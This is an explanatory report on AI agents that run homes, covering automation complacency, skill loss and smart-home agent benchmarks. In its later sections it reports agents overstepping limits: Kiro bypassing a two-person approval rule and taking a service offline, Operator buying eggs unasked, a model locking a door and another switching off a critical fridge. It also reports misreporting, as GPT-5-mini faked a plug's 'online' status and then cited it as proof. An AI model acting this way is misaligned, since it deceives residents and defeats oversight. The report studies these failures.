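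The most promising result came from showing people the information behind the machine's advice. Wickens reports on 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of good advice, the aid recommended a climb into another aircraft's path. The ordinary radar screen showed positions from above, so users couldn't easily see the danger. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitude. They did slightly better than the others while the aid was right and much better when it first failed.

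The side view showed facts about the aircraft that did not come from the aid. A home agent's explanation of its own choice may instead repeat the agent's mistake. If an agent wrongly registers the bedroom window as shut, it will give a fluent explanation for keeping the heating on. A thermometer reading or a photograph of the window would give the resident a better chance of catching the error.

### Feeling in control of a robot

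A resident can feel that they lack control over the home even when it works perfectly. Researchers measure the feeling of control, or sense of agency, by asking people about it or by indirect methods. In one indirect method, people estimate the time between an action and its effect, and they tend to judge the gap as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that recent work has questioned whether such methods predict anything that matters to users.

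Yang and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Bruno Berberian and colleagues for the finding that people's sense of agency over a machine can weaken as the machine does more by itself. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Collier and colleagues in which giving an object-grasping robot more autonomy improved its performance but reduced the user's sense of agency. People may therefore feel less in control of a machine that serves them better.

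Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about household robots. Participants watched a 90-second video of a wheeled robot and read descriptions of four versions of it. The user steered the first version remotely. The second worked alone after the user taught it by demonstration. A professional operator steered the third from elsewhere. The fourth was fully autonomous, ran a program written by its manufacturer, and sometimes decided for itself that a chore needed doing. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each version on a five-point scale.

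The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. It starts at 3.37 for a robot that the user steers. It subtracts 0.87 if the robot acts alone and 2.00 if an outsider programs or steers it, then adds back 0.98 if both are true.

| Version of the robot | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | 3.37 | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user, acts alone | 3.37 − 0.87 | 2.5 |
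| Programmed by the maker, acts alone | 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 | 1.5 |
| Steered by a hired operator | 3.37 − 2.00 | 1.4 |

An outsider's involvement lowered the sense of agency more than twice as much as the robot's acting alone. When an outsider was in charge, it made little difference whether the robot or a person made the movements. The model's estimate of the sense of agency is 1.25 higher for people who said they trusted outsiders. This raises the estimate for the hired operator to 2.6, about the same as for the robot that the user had taught.

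By analogy, a routine that a resident wrote should feel more like their own than a home agent's choice, even if both turn on the same radiator at the same time. The study gives only modest support for this, because nobody used a robot. Participants also read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, while the description of the fully autonomous robot included no override. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two ratings.

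Preferences also changed with the task. People mostly chose one of the two robots that act alone for watering plants and fetching the mail, but they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves for playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog. The preference for steering was stronger when the robot had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch medicine after surgery, and people ranked the fully autonomous robot last for both tasks.

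### When the house raises the alarm

Henkel and colleagues found that people want more automation when there is danger, which looks like the opposite result. They put 48 people, nearly all of them students, one at a time into a small experimental house on their university campus in Darmstadt, Germany. Each person sorted 200 coloured cubes, as a stand-in for housework, while the house issued simulated warnings about a nearby gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry soil in a flowerpot.

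The researchers gave each person one of three versions of the system. The manual version recommended actions, such as closing the windows, and left the person to carry them out. In the timed version, people who pressed a button for details then had 30 seconds to cancel before the house acted. The immediate version acted at once and let people stop or undo most of what it did.

Participants wanted significantly more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life, whichever version they had tried. They felt more interrupted by the manual version than by the timed one, especially in dangerous situations. The versions did not differ significantly in how stressful people found the house's response.

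The level of automation alone had no significant effect on how much control people felt they had. People with the immediate version felt more in control than people with the timed one during the gas leak, but less in control during the heat warning. The most likely explanation is that they agreed with the house closing the doors and windows against the gas but disagreed with it opening them because of the heat. Several people pressed the button to cancel or undo the opening.

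A follow-up study supports this explanation. Henkel and colleagues showed videos of the warnings to 16 people aged 19 to 67 and interviewed them. Interviewees praised the response to gas, and one pointed out that it was faster than going round a large flat by hand. Some feared that opening up the house would let in hot air or burglars. Others worried about falling when the house turned off the lights to save electricity during the power cut. One had lived in a dormitory where automatic shutters moved at six every morning, and said that unwanted automation makes a person feel "a bit patronized".

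When the researchers asked how the house should get permission, eight interviewees preferred that it act unless someone cancelled in time, five preferred that it wait for approval, and three couldn't decide. One argument against waiting for approval was that a resident might be unconscious during a fire, while one argument for it was that a busy person may forget to cancel. The answers depended heavily on the consequences of a mistake. The median wait interviewees would allow was 7.5 seconds before closing the windows in a suspected fire, and 24 hours before buying a new air filter when the air was poor.

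The robot study and the Darmstadt study disagree less than they seem to. With a gas leak, the danger is already there, speed matters, and closing a window by mistake does little harm. With the allergic child's snack, the robot may create the danger, and a person usually has time to do the job. People seem to want a machine to act alone when delay is the greater risk, but to want control when the greater risk is an error by the machine. A setting that gives a home agent more freedom in "high-risk situations" would therefore suit the gas leak but not the snack.

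### How far the results apply to a home

Automation fails far more often in the laboratory than in a house. In Skitka's test the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, whereas a boiler may run for three winters without a fault. Wickens's experiments, with a single failure after a long run of success, are closer to home conditions, but that run lasted only hours. A resident who has seen no failure in three years probably checks less often than any participant did, which may be sensible, as the dehumidifier example showed.

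The participants also had a duty to monitor the machine, which residents don't, so the experiments may overestimate how well residents watch. Two other differences may make the experiments underestimate it. A gauge in Skitka's test returned to normal after ten seconds, and anyone who had not responded by then had missed the event, whereas a cold room stays cold until someone notices. The students also lost nothing by missing a gauge, while a family pays for its own burst pipe. Because these differences may bias the results in opposite directions, the figure of 2.4 misses in six can't be applied to a house.

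Comparisons within an experiment should apply to homes better than the exact percentages do. Divided attention probably makes people miss faults in a kitchen as it does in a simulator. But the aids in these experiments mostly displayed short notices or simple guidance, while a home agent can answer questions in fluent sentences. People could check less because the answers sound considered, or more because asking takes little effort.

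The samples leave out many of the people who might gain most from an AI-run home. Everyone in the robot survey was under 35, and Yang and colleagues say that researchers need to work with physically disabled people, whose preferences may differ. The students in the Darmstadt house were also unusually keen on technology, scoring 4.5 on a six-point scale, compared with an average of 3.6 in a sample of German citizens. They received each warning only once, during a visit of about 45 minutes, and knew that no danger was real. People who welcomed the automatic windows during the visit might feel differently after repeated false alarms at night.

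Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that complex systems are essentially unpredictable, so experiments can't reliably forecast how people will perform in them. The objection may apply to a house where an agent, a learned timetable and several forgotten routines all control the same radiators.

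## Studies of skills handed over to machines

The monitoring experiments lasted minutes or hours, too short for anyone to lose a skill. Studies of skill loss cover longer periods, but people discussing them often confuse three different effects.

The January house has an example of each. The father's skill with the boiler has faded, and his daughter never learned. The mother can read a pressure gauge but has stopped looking at it because she expects the app to warn her. She is easing off but, unlike the other two, has not been deskilled, since she would probably start checking the gauge again within a week if the app disappeared.

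To show that a skill fades, researchers have to test people who already have it, give some of them the machine for months, then take it away and test everyone again. The rest carry on without the machine as a comparison group, because performance also changes with age, season and workload. To show that a machine stops people learning, researchers need to choose at random which beginners learn with it, then test them all without it. People who are only easing off perform poorly while the machine is around and recover quickly, without retraining, once it has gone.

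### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

The most widely discussed study of fading skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths before they turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced such software and about three months afterwards. The date determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could identify the examinations that doctors did without it.

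The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it.

The fall in detection may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer growths to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first three months had been unusually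 good by chance.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed unaided a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials usually find that the software raises detection, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it.

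In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

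| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | AI period, software off | AI period, software on | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | – | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | – | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When they no longer had it, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. Allowing for chance, the figures for experienced doctors are consistent with anything between a lasting fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A small lasting loss is therefore possible, but probably not one as large as the six points in Poland.

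Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the fall in their performance may be temporary and end once the software is gone. The doctors may have been making less effort. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and in the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI.

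The Norwegian trial had no comparison group. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first. They should have improved in that time anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Most of the other doctors did many more, so a loss that wore off after the first few would barely show in their results.

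*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and listed seasonal variation among the other possible explanations. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another 2026 review, is slightly less cautious and describes skill loss as a potential risk that emerging evidence suggests may be real. The evidence that experts permanently lose skills to AI is therefore weak so far. There is somewhat better evidence that they try less hard while AI is available, which is consistent with the laboratory work on complacency.

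### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI chatbot. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

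The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. It was not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from having to work out the causes themselves.

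Results varied greatly with how people used the chatbot. The four people who let it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to check or repair their work, saved no time, taking 31 minutes, and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scoring 65% in 22 minutes. Two had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn to begin with.

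The session took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last through months of real work, when a programmer would have more reason to learn the library. It also didn't compare the chatbot with a helpful colleague, who might hinder learning just as much by taking over the keyboard.

Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less with AI agents than with a chatbot, because agents need less human participation. A home agent gives residents even less to learn from, because someone who says "I'm cold" gets a warmer room without seeing the steps in between. The boiler owner's daughter is in much the same position as the programmers who let the chatbot write everything, but unlike them, she may not know there was anything to learn.

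AI can also make people dependent without deskilling them. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. They hadn't lost the skill, because they had never learned it. A resident who can set up complicated routines only by describing them to an assistant is dependent in the same way, but still better off than someone who can't set them up at all.

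### Drivers and satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to home automation than colonoscopy is, because ordinary people have used it for years without training or supervision. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. The researchers estimated how many hours each driver had used satellite navigation, then had them all find objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks.

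Heavier users noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and relied less on the relative positions of landmarks to find their way. The links were weak. For example, the correlation between lifetime use and map drawing was −0.22, so lifetime use accounted for about 5% of the differences between people in map drawing. Nine of the 33 correlations in this part of the study were statistically significant under one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the direction the researchers expected.

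Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing and on one of two memory trials. Retesting the same people could reveal a fading skill, but in a group of 13, one or two unusual drivers can produce a strong correlation.

The drivers also chose how much to use the device, so people who were bad at finding their way may have used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But in their study these ratings were a poor guide to ability. The ratings had no significant link with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the memory trials. A driver could navigate badly, rely on the device for that reason and still report a good sense of direction.

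*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found no significant association between reliance on GPS and the length of players' routes in Sea Hero Quest. In this phone game, players study a map and then steer a boat to a series of goals, and their performance predicts how well they find their way in real places. About 820 people in the United States played the game and answered all but one of the questions in Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire on reliance. The study was not an exact repeat of Dahmani and Bohbot's, since steering to a goal is a different task from remembering objects in a maze, and like theirs it compared people at a single point in time.

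Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used satellite navigation more tended to have slightly poorer knowledge of their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Satellite navigation use had no clear link with wayfinding, the ability to choose and follow a route. The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate to high risk of bias.

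The results on knowledge of the surroundings depended on the method. All five studies that asked people about their habits found that heavier users knew less. Of six experiments in which researchers had some people use a device, two found that these people learned the place better, two found that they learned it worse, and two found no difference. Part of the link between heavier use and knowing less may therefore come from who chooses to use the device. *How is GPS used?* describes earlier studies that link dependence on GPS with greater anxiety about finding one's way and less willingness to explore, and anxious people have good reason to want directions. But the experiments were short, so they would not show harm from years of use.

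Not learning a particular route is also much less serious than losing the ability to navigate. A visitor who follows spoken directions across Montreal and can't retrace the journey could still learn the city with a map and a free afternoon.

### Cooking, heating, repairs and remembering

None of these studies tested a household skill, and the only people they followed for more than a year were doctors and 13 Montreal drivers. Conclusions about residents who hand over tasks such as cooking or heating therefore rely on analogy, which works better for some skills than for others.

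Heating a house well depends mostly on local knowledge, such as how long the living room takes to warm up and which bedroom gets damp with the door shut. Knowing a route is similar. A family that moves into a house where an agent already runs the heating may never learn these things, but could probably learn most of them in a few cold weeks. People who had heated other houses by hand would still know what to look for.

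The skill of finding and fixing faults looks more at risk. It is the closest household equivalent to the fault-finding questions on which the programmers with AI did worst, and the programmers without AI seem to have learned from the errors they ran into. If an agent restarts a stalled boiler before anyone wakes up, the family gets no practice. But most residents have few skills of this kind to lose, because boilers break down so rarely that they had little practice even before they had an agent. The agent may still prevent them from learning.

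The effect on cooking skills depends largely on which tasks the machine takes over. If an agent plans the meals and orders the food, residents still practise chopping and frying but may get less practice at planning. A teenager who follows an app's instructions step by step may learn as little as the programmers who let AI write their code, but could learn a good deal by asking questions, such as why a sauce split.

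People who get reminders from a home agent will most likely make less effort to remember things themselves. Someone reminded of bin day has less reason to keep the day in mind, and would probably start remembering it again if the reminders stopped. But the household could permanently lose information that is only in the agent's records, such as when someone last serviced the boiler or which relative is allergic to nuts. A paper copy solves this more easily than memory training.

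A direct test would give home agents to a randomly chosen half of a group of households, then switch the agents off after a year or two. Researchers would ask everyone, including the teenagers, to restart the boiler and cook a meal from what was in the cupboard. They would set these tasks both at the start and after the switch-off, to distinguish skills that had faded from skills people never had. Residents who had stopped doing the tasks but kept the skills should manage on the first day. Repeating the tasks two weeks later would show how quickly the others could catch up.

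### Which lost skills matter

Most people in rich countries no longer light a fire to keep warm or wash sheets by hand, and few are worse off for it. They have more time, and the skills would be of little use to them now. By this reasoning, residents who can't program a thermostat are no more cause for worry than people who can't use a washboard.

The argument is convincing for laundry, but the reasons don't apply to every skill. Washing machines seldom break, and dirty sheets do little harm for several days. Anyone can learn within an hour to wash a sheet in a bath, and a neighbour or launderette usually has a working machine. People can also easily see whether a sheet is clean without knowing how to wash it, whereas a programmer who can't read code can't easily tell whether AI-written code is safe.

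These reasons suggest a test for other skills. Let f be the number of times a year that the machine fails and someone has to do the job by hand. Let h be the harm done in each hour that the job waits. Let d be the extra hours that a household without the skill needs, which is either the time it takes to relearn the skill or the time it takes someone else to come and help, whichever is shorter. Then:

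yearly cost of the lost skill ≈ f × h × d

The skill is worth keeping up if this cost is higher than the cost of practising. The table compares the two costs for an automatic coffee machine and for a burst water pipe in a house with an automatic shut-off valve. The figures are invented, and an hour of practice costs $20 in both cases.

| | Making coffee | Shutting off the water |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that need a person | 2 a year | 1 in 20 years |
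| Harm for each hour of delay | $1 | $3,000 |
| Extra delay without the skill | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Yearly cost of the lost skill | $0.33 | $75 |
| Practice that keeps the skill | 5 minutes a month | 5 minutes a year |
| Yearly cost of practice | $20 | $1.67 |

The coffee machine fails 40 times as often, yet losing the skill of making coffee by hand hardly matters. Practising it would be worthwhile only for someone who would pay more than $60 to avoid an hour without coffee. This test ignores pleasure, and people who enjoy making coffee by hand have a better reason to carry on. Practising turning off the water would still be worthwhile if the damage were a tenth of the assumed figure. This means walking to the stopcock once a year and turning it, which also shows whether it has seized up.

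The formula fails for a gas leak, as the earlier one did for a smoke alarm, because nothing may happen for an hour before an explosion kills someone. Residents have no time to relearn anything, and stopping to ask an assistant for instructions keeps them in danger. They need to know beforehand whether their supplier wants them to close the valve or leave at once, and which number to call from outside. Learning this takes a few minutes, so the result of the test is clear even without a figure for h.

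Help from other people is the least dependable part of the test, since a hard frost can lengthen the wait for a plumber from two hours to two days. Neighbours can help only if they have kept the skill themselves, and the one who knows about boilers may have learned on a boiler that broke down every winter. Help within the family can fail too. If only one person knows where the stopcock is, the others may not be able to turn off the water when a pipe bursts while that person is out.

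## Tests of AI agents that run homes

Losing a household skill matters more when the machine that replaced it fails often. Most of the evidence on home agents' failures comes from simulated houses, where researchers can test hundreds of requests without wrong commands causing real harm.

### How a test works

The simulated house is a program that lists the rooms, the devices in each room and their current settings. The agent receives a request, for example to turn on every kitchen light that is off and set it to 70% brightness. It can look up devices and send them commands, and the simulator rejects any command that the device doesn't support. When the agent stops, a checking program compares the state of the house with the requested state. The agent fails if even one kitchen light is still off, or if it changed something it should have left alone, such as a lamp in the hall.

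*SMH-Bench* (2026) works this way. Kuan Li, Shuo Zhang and colleagues published it in June, and the team includes researchers at Midea, which makes household appliances. The test has 1,100 requests, set in homes that range from small flats with an average of five or six devices to a 31-room house with 135. Some requests call for an answer or a question rather than a command. Another model, GPT-5, graded those replies, and its grades matched those of human reviewers on 98% of a sample of 200.

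The researchers tested 13 models. The table shows the share of requests that each of four models handled correctly in the version of the test closest to real use, where the agent starts with only a list of rooms and devices and has to look up the rest. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the 13, could run on an ordinary home computer.

| Type of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
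|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple command | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Vague request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 72.0% |
| New routine | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% | 21.3% |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 65.0% |
| Remembered preference | 86.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.0% |
| Question about the house | 88.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% |
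| All requests | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% | 56.5% |

Agents are weakest at creating new routines. If a household asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for five, and each had a 64% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 11% of the time (0.64⁵). These mistakes are also the hardest to notice, since a resident may not discover for months that a routine for turning the heating down during holidays has the wrong condition.

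Agents made more mistakes in bigger houses. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 90% of requests correctly in the small flats and 79% in the 31-room house. On requests that involved several devices or conditions, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 81% to 14%. All the large-house requests used the same house, so some of the drop may be due to its particular features. It also had 135 devices, and few families own that many. But a household that keeps adding devices will probably see its agent make more mistakes.

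### Commands that never take effect

Many failures in *SMH-Bench* came after the agent had understood the request. In one case, an agent had to start the water heater in a particular bathroom. It found the right heater and the right command, but the command required a mode, an amount of water and a temperature. The agent supplied only the mode, so the simulator rejected the command. Such missing details made up 40% of the errors the researchers classified for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

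In another case, the user asked for a routine that would light the stairs and corridor at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The agent inspected the sensors, asked the user to confirm something about which were available, and stopped without creating the routine. A third agent was asked to make a reception room feel welcoming with lights, air conditioning and music. It spent so many steps inspecting lamps that it had adjusted only one by the time it reached the ten-step limit. That failure is partly due to the test's limit. A company could allow more steps, although each one would lengthen the wait.

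The checking program inspects the house and ignores what the agent says it has done to the devices, but a resident often has only the agent's word. A resident who is told that the water is heating has little reason to check before getting into the shower.

Scheduling was the hardest kind of task for the 18 agents tested in *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 600 requests for a simulated house in which time can run fast, so they could quickly check, for example, whether the kitchen lights went off when the dishwasher finished. The simulator confirms that it has stored a schedule but doesn't check whether the commands will work, because a device's state may change before they run, as it may in a real home. If a command fails at six in the morning, the agent gets no error message, and it may already have told the resident the night before that everything was set.

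GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better at scheduling but took three to five times as long. Seo and colleagues consider that impractical for real-time use. The delay would be annoying when switching on a light, but it seems acceptable when setting up a routine that will run every day for years.

Agents also need to recognise when they can't do what someone asks. *HomeBench* (2025), by Silin Li and colleagues, includes requests that mix possible and impossible instructions for several devices. The best model in the original test handled only 38% of these correctly, according to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez. In October 2026 they reported results for six other models on 250 of the same requests. The best, a Grok model from xAI, scored 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of the agent's commands that were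 right with the share of the right commands that it gave. Partly correct answers count towards F1, so the 38% and 90% aren't directly comparable, but the difference probably reflects real progress. Gemma 2, an older and smaller model, never got above 38% even on F1.

### Pointing, noises and "my room"

People at home often say "turn that off" and point. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in September on spoken requests that came with pictures or video and the sounds of the room. It also tested people on the same tasks. The table shows how often people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, achieved what the speaker wanted.

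| How the speaker identified the device | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| By pointing | 89.4% | 71.5% |
| By its sound | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| By direction, such as "on my right" | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| By owner, such as "my room" | 80.4% | 57.3% |

The model did about as well as people when the speaker named the device. This comparison is useful because people fail some of these artificial tasks too, and *SMH-Bench* gives no human score.

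The researchers examined the mistakes of four other models. When a model chose the wrong device after someone pointed, it picked the one nearest the speaker's hand or body about half the time. Three of the models got left and right wrong in over 70% of cases when the speaker faced the camera. When someone said "my room", the models often failed to look up who was speaking, and sometimes chose a device in the room where the speaker was standing. If a daughter in the kitchen asks for the heater in her room to be turned off, such a model might turn off the kitchen heater while her father is eating there.

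The makers of several of these models have since released stronger ones, which would probably score higher. But a company might not use its strongest model to control a lamp, because stronger models are usually slower and cost more to run.

### When the power fails

Most tests use a house where everything works. *SmartBench* (2026), by Qingsong Zou and colleagues, instead tested whether models could recognise unsafe settings and faulty devices. It concluded in March that they were still far from doing so reliably.

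In their October paper, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also wrote 50 failure cases with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, covering problems such as cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings and faulty updates. They scored six models on 25 of the cases, with no human participants. Average F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%. They concluded that models working step by step generally did better than models answering once, but the differences were small compared with the margins of error, which were mostly 7 to 10 points either way. Some sensible responses may also have scored low because they differed from the expected ones.

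Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez next ran a more realistic test, described in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (November 2026). Nine models managed simulated devices through Home Assistant, a widely used free program for running a smart home. The researchers staged 810 power cuts, some with up to four hours' warning. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, disconnected or with the wrong settings.

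With the researchers' original instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired 96% of the faults, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 94%, and GPT-5-nano repaired 20%. The Qwen result is encouraging for anyone worried about dependence, because that model can run on a computer in the house, on battery power and without internet. All the runs used the same test home, so the percentages may differ in other homes.

Some of the mistakes would have been serious in a real house. One model switched off the fridge to save power, although it was marked as critical. GPT-5-mini couldn't reconnect a dead television plug, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online". It then used that status as evidence that the plug was working. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, but the agent had made this failure harder to see. A false status like this on a medical device or a security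 camera could leave a resident relying on equipment that was off.

The researchers also used software to write longer, more detailed instructions for the agents. With these, Qwen3.8-27B left more charge in the electric car, which the family might need to evacuate, but it met only 62% of essential devices' power needs, down from 84%. Few residents would know that an update to an agent's instructions had changed what their house did in a power cut.

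### Fifteen people try a home agent

Simulated tests leave out the resident's experience. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) describes IoTGPT, an agent that splits a request into small tasks and remembers the commands for each one. Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 took part in two studies of it, in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes.

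In one study, participants rated the commands that IoTGPT and two older research agents, SAGE and Sasha, produced for requests such as "help me cool off". On a seven-point scale of whether the agent had included all the necessary commands, IoTGPT scored 5.95, SAGE 3.68 and Sasha 2.47. IoTGPT still scored 5.78 after the researchers changed some of the devices, for example by replacing the air conditioner with a fan. But participants judged the results against the habits of an invented resident, not their own.

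In the other study, participants set up three routines with each agent and with Samsung's SmartThings app. In the app, the hardest routine, which prepared a bedroom for sleep, took almost three times as long to set up as the easiest, which turned on a light when the fridge opened. With IoTGPT, it took 28% longer. Participants also found IoTGPT less tiring and easier to use than the app. SAGE failed every attempt at the two harder routines because it treated a request for a rule as a request to act immediately.

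Some people had trouble choosing settings in the app. One didn't know what would make a house feel like a cinema, and another wasn't sure whether the settings were right. An agent helps such people do more, but they may be unable to adjust the result without it. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether that happens, and Yu and colleagues call for longer studies.

One participant reported that a system had suddenly raised the television volume to 100. IoTGPT relies on users to catch such commands by reviewing them before they run. Its designers acknowledge that this is a burden and suggest adding a limit, such as a maximum volume of 50.

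### Correct rules with a result nobody chose

An agent could pass all these tests and still leave a house in a bad state, because routines that each work properly can combine badly. Suppose a family has one rule that turns on the living-room heater when someone arrives and another that opens the windows when the room is above 27 degrees. The heater rule makes sense in winter, and the window rule makes sense in summer.

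A family's home has one rule that starts the heater when the daughter comes home and another that opens the windows when the room goes above 27 degrees. No rule turns the heater off or closes the windows. On a January afternoon the daughter comes home at four and leaves again ten minutes later. The room warms from 17 degrees to just over 27 by six o'clock, so the windows open and the room cools. The house is now empty, with the heater running and the windows open, although both rules worked as the family had set them.

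Neither rule mentions the other's device. They affect each other through the heat in the room, so someone who reads the rules one at a time will find no mistake. The checking program in *SMH-Bench* would also miss the problem, because it compares each new routine's trigger and action with the intended ones. The family could prevent the problem by adding a condition that the windows open only when someone is home, or a rule that turns off the heater when everyone leaves. But they have to spot the link first, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 rules and 435 for 30.

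Researchers have found many such links in real collections of rules. Wenbo Ding and Hongxin Hu, in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (2018), analysed 185 official apps for SmartThings. They found 162 hidden chains in which one app could set off another through the physical surroundings, and rated 37 of them highly risky. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Qi Wang, Pubali Datta and colleagues used the popularity of 315,393 rules on IFTTT, a service for linking devices and apps, to construct plausible households. In 66% of these, the rules could interact in ways that created a vulnerability. Both studies counted possible interactions and did not measure how often they happen in real homes.

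Home agents could make the problem worse by writing rules faster than anyone reads them, especially now that outside agents can add automations to a Google home. They could also help. Seo and colleagues suggest that agents could try out their actions in a simulator before using them in a real home. A simulator that calculated how the heater warms the room could show the windows opening, but only if someone tested a winter afternoon when nobody was home.

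### Permissions that stretch

Agents sometimes add actions that nobody requested. In an automated test of 97 requests, IoTGPT at first added commands that weren't in the expected answer in 8 to 21 cases, depending on the language model it used. When asked to save energy if nobody was home, it also locked the door. Many residents would welcome that, but it could shut out a child who had gone to play next door without a key.

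*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents involving AI agents of all kinds into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type. The most common, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The incidents come from two public databases of cases that caused harm or controversy, so the counts don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

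Another 44 incidents involved permissions that had extended beyond their original purpose. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

A family might give an agent broad access for one task and later use that access for another without ever deciding to allow it. Suppose they connect an agent in March to count loads of laundry, which gives it access to every device and the event history. In July a parent asks it when their son came home last night, and it answers from the doorbell camera. If the agent's permission had covered only the washing machine, or expired after a month, the family would have had to decide whether to let it answer such questions. Narrow permissions also limit the damage when someone hides hostile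 instructions in a message that the agent reads.

### Blocking, asking, undoing and recording

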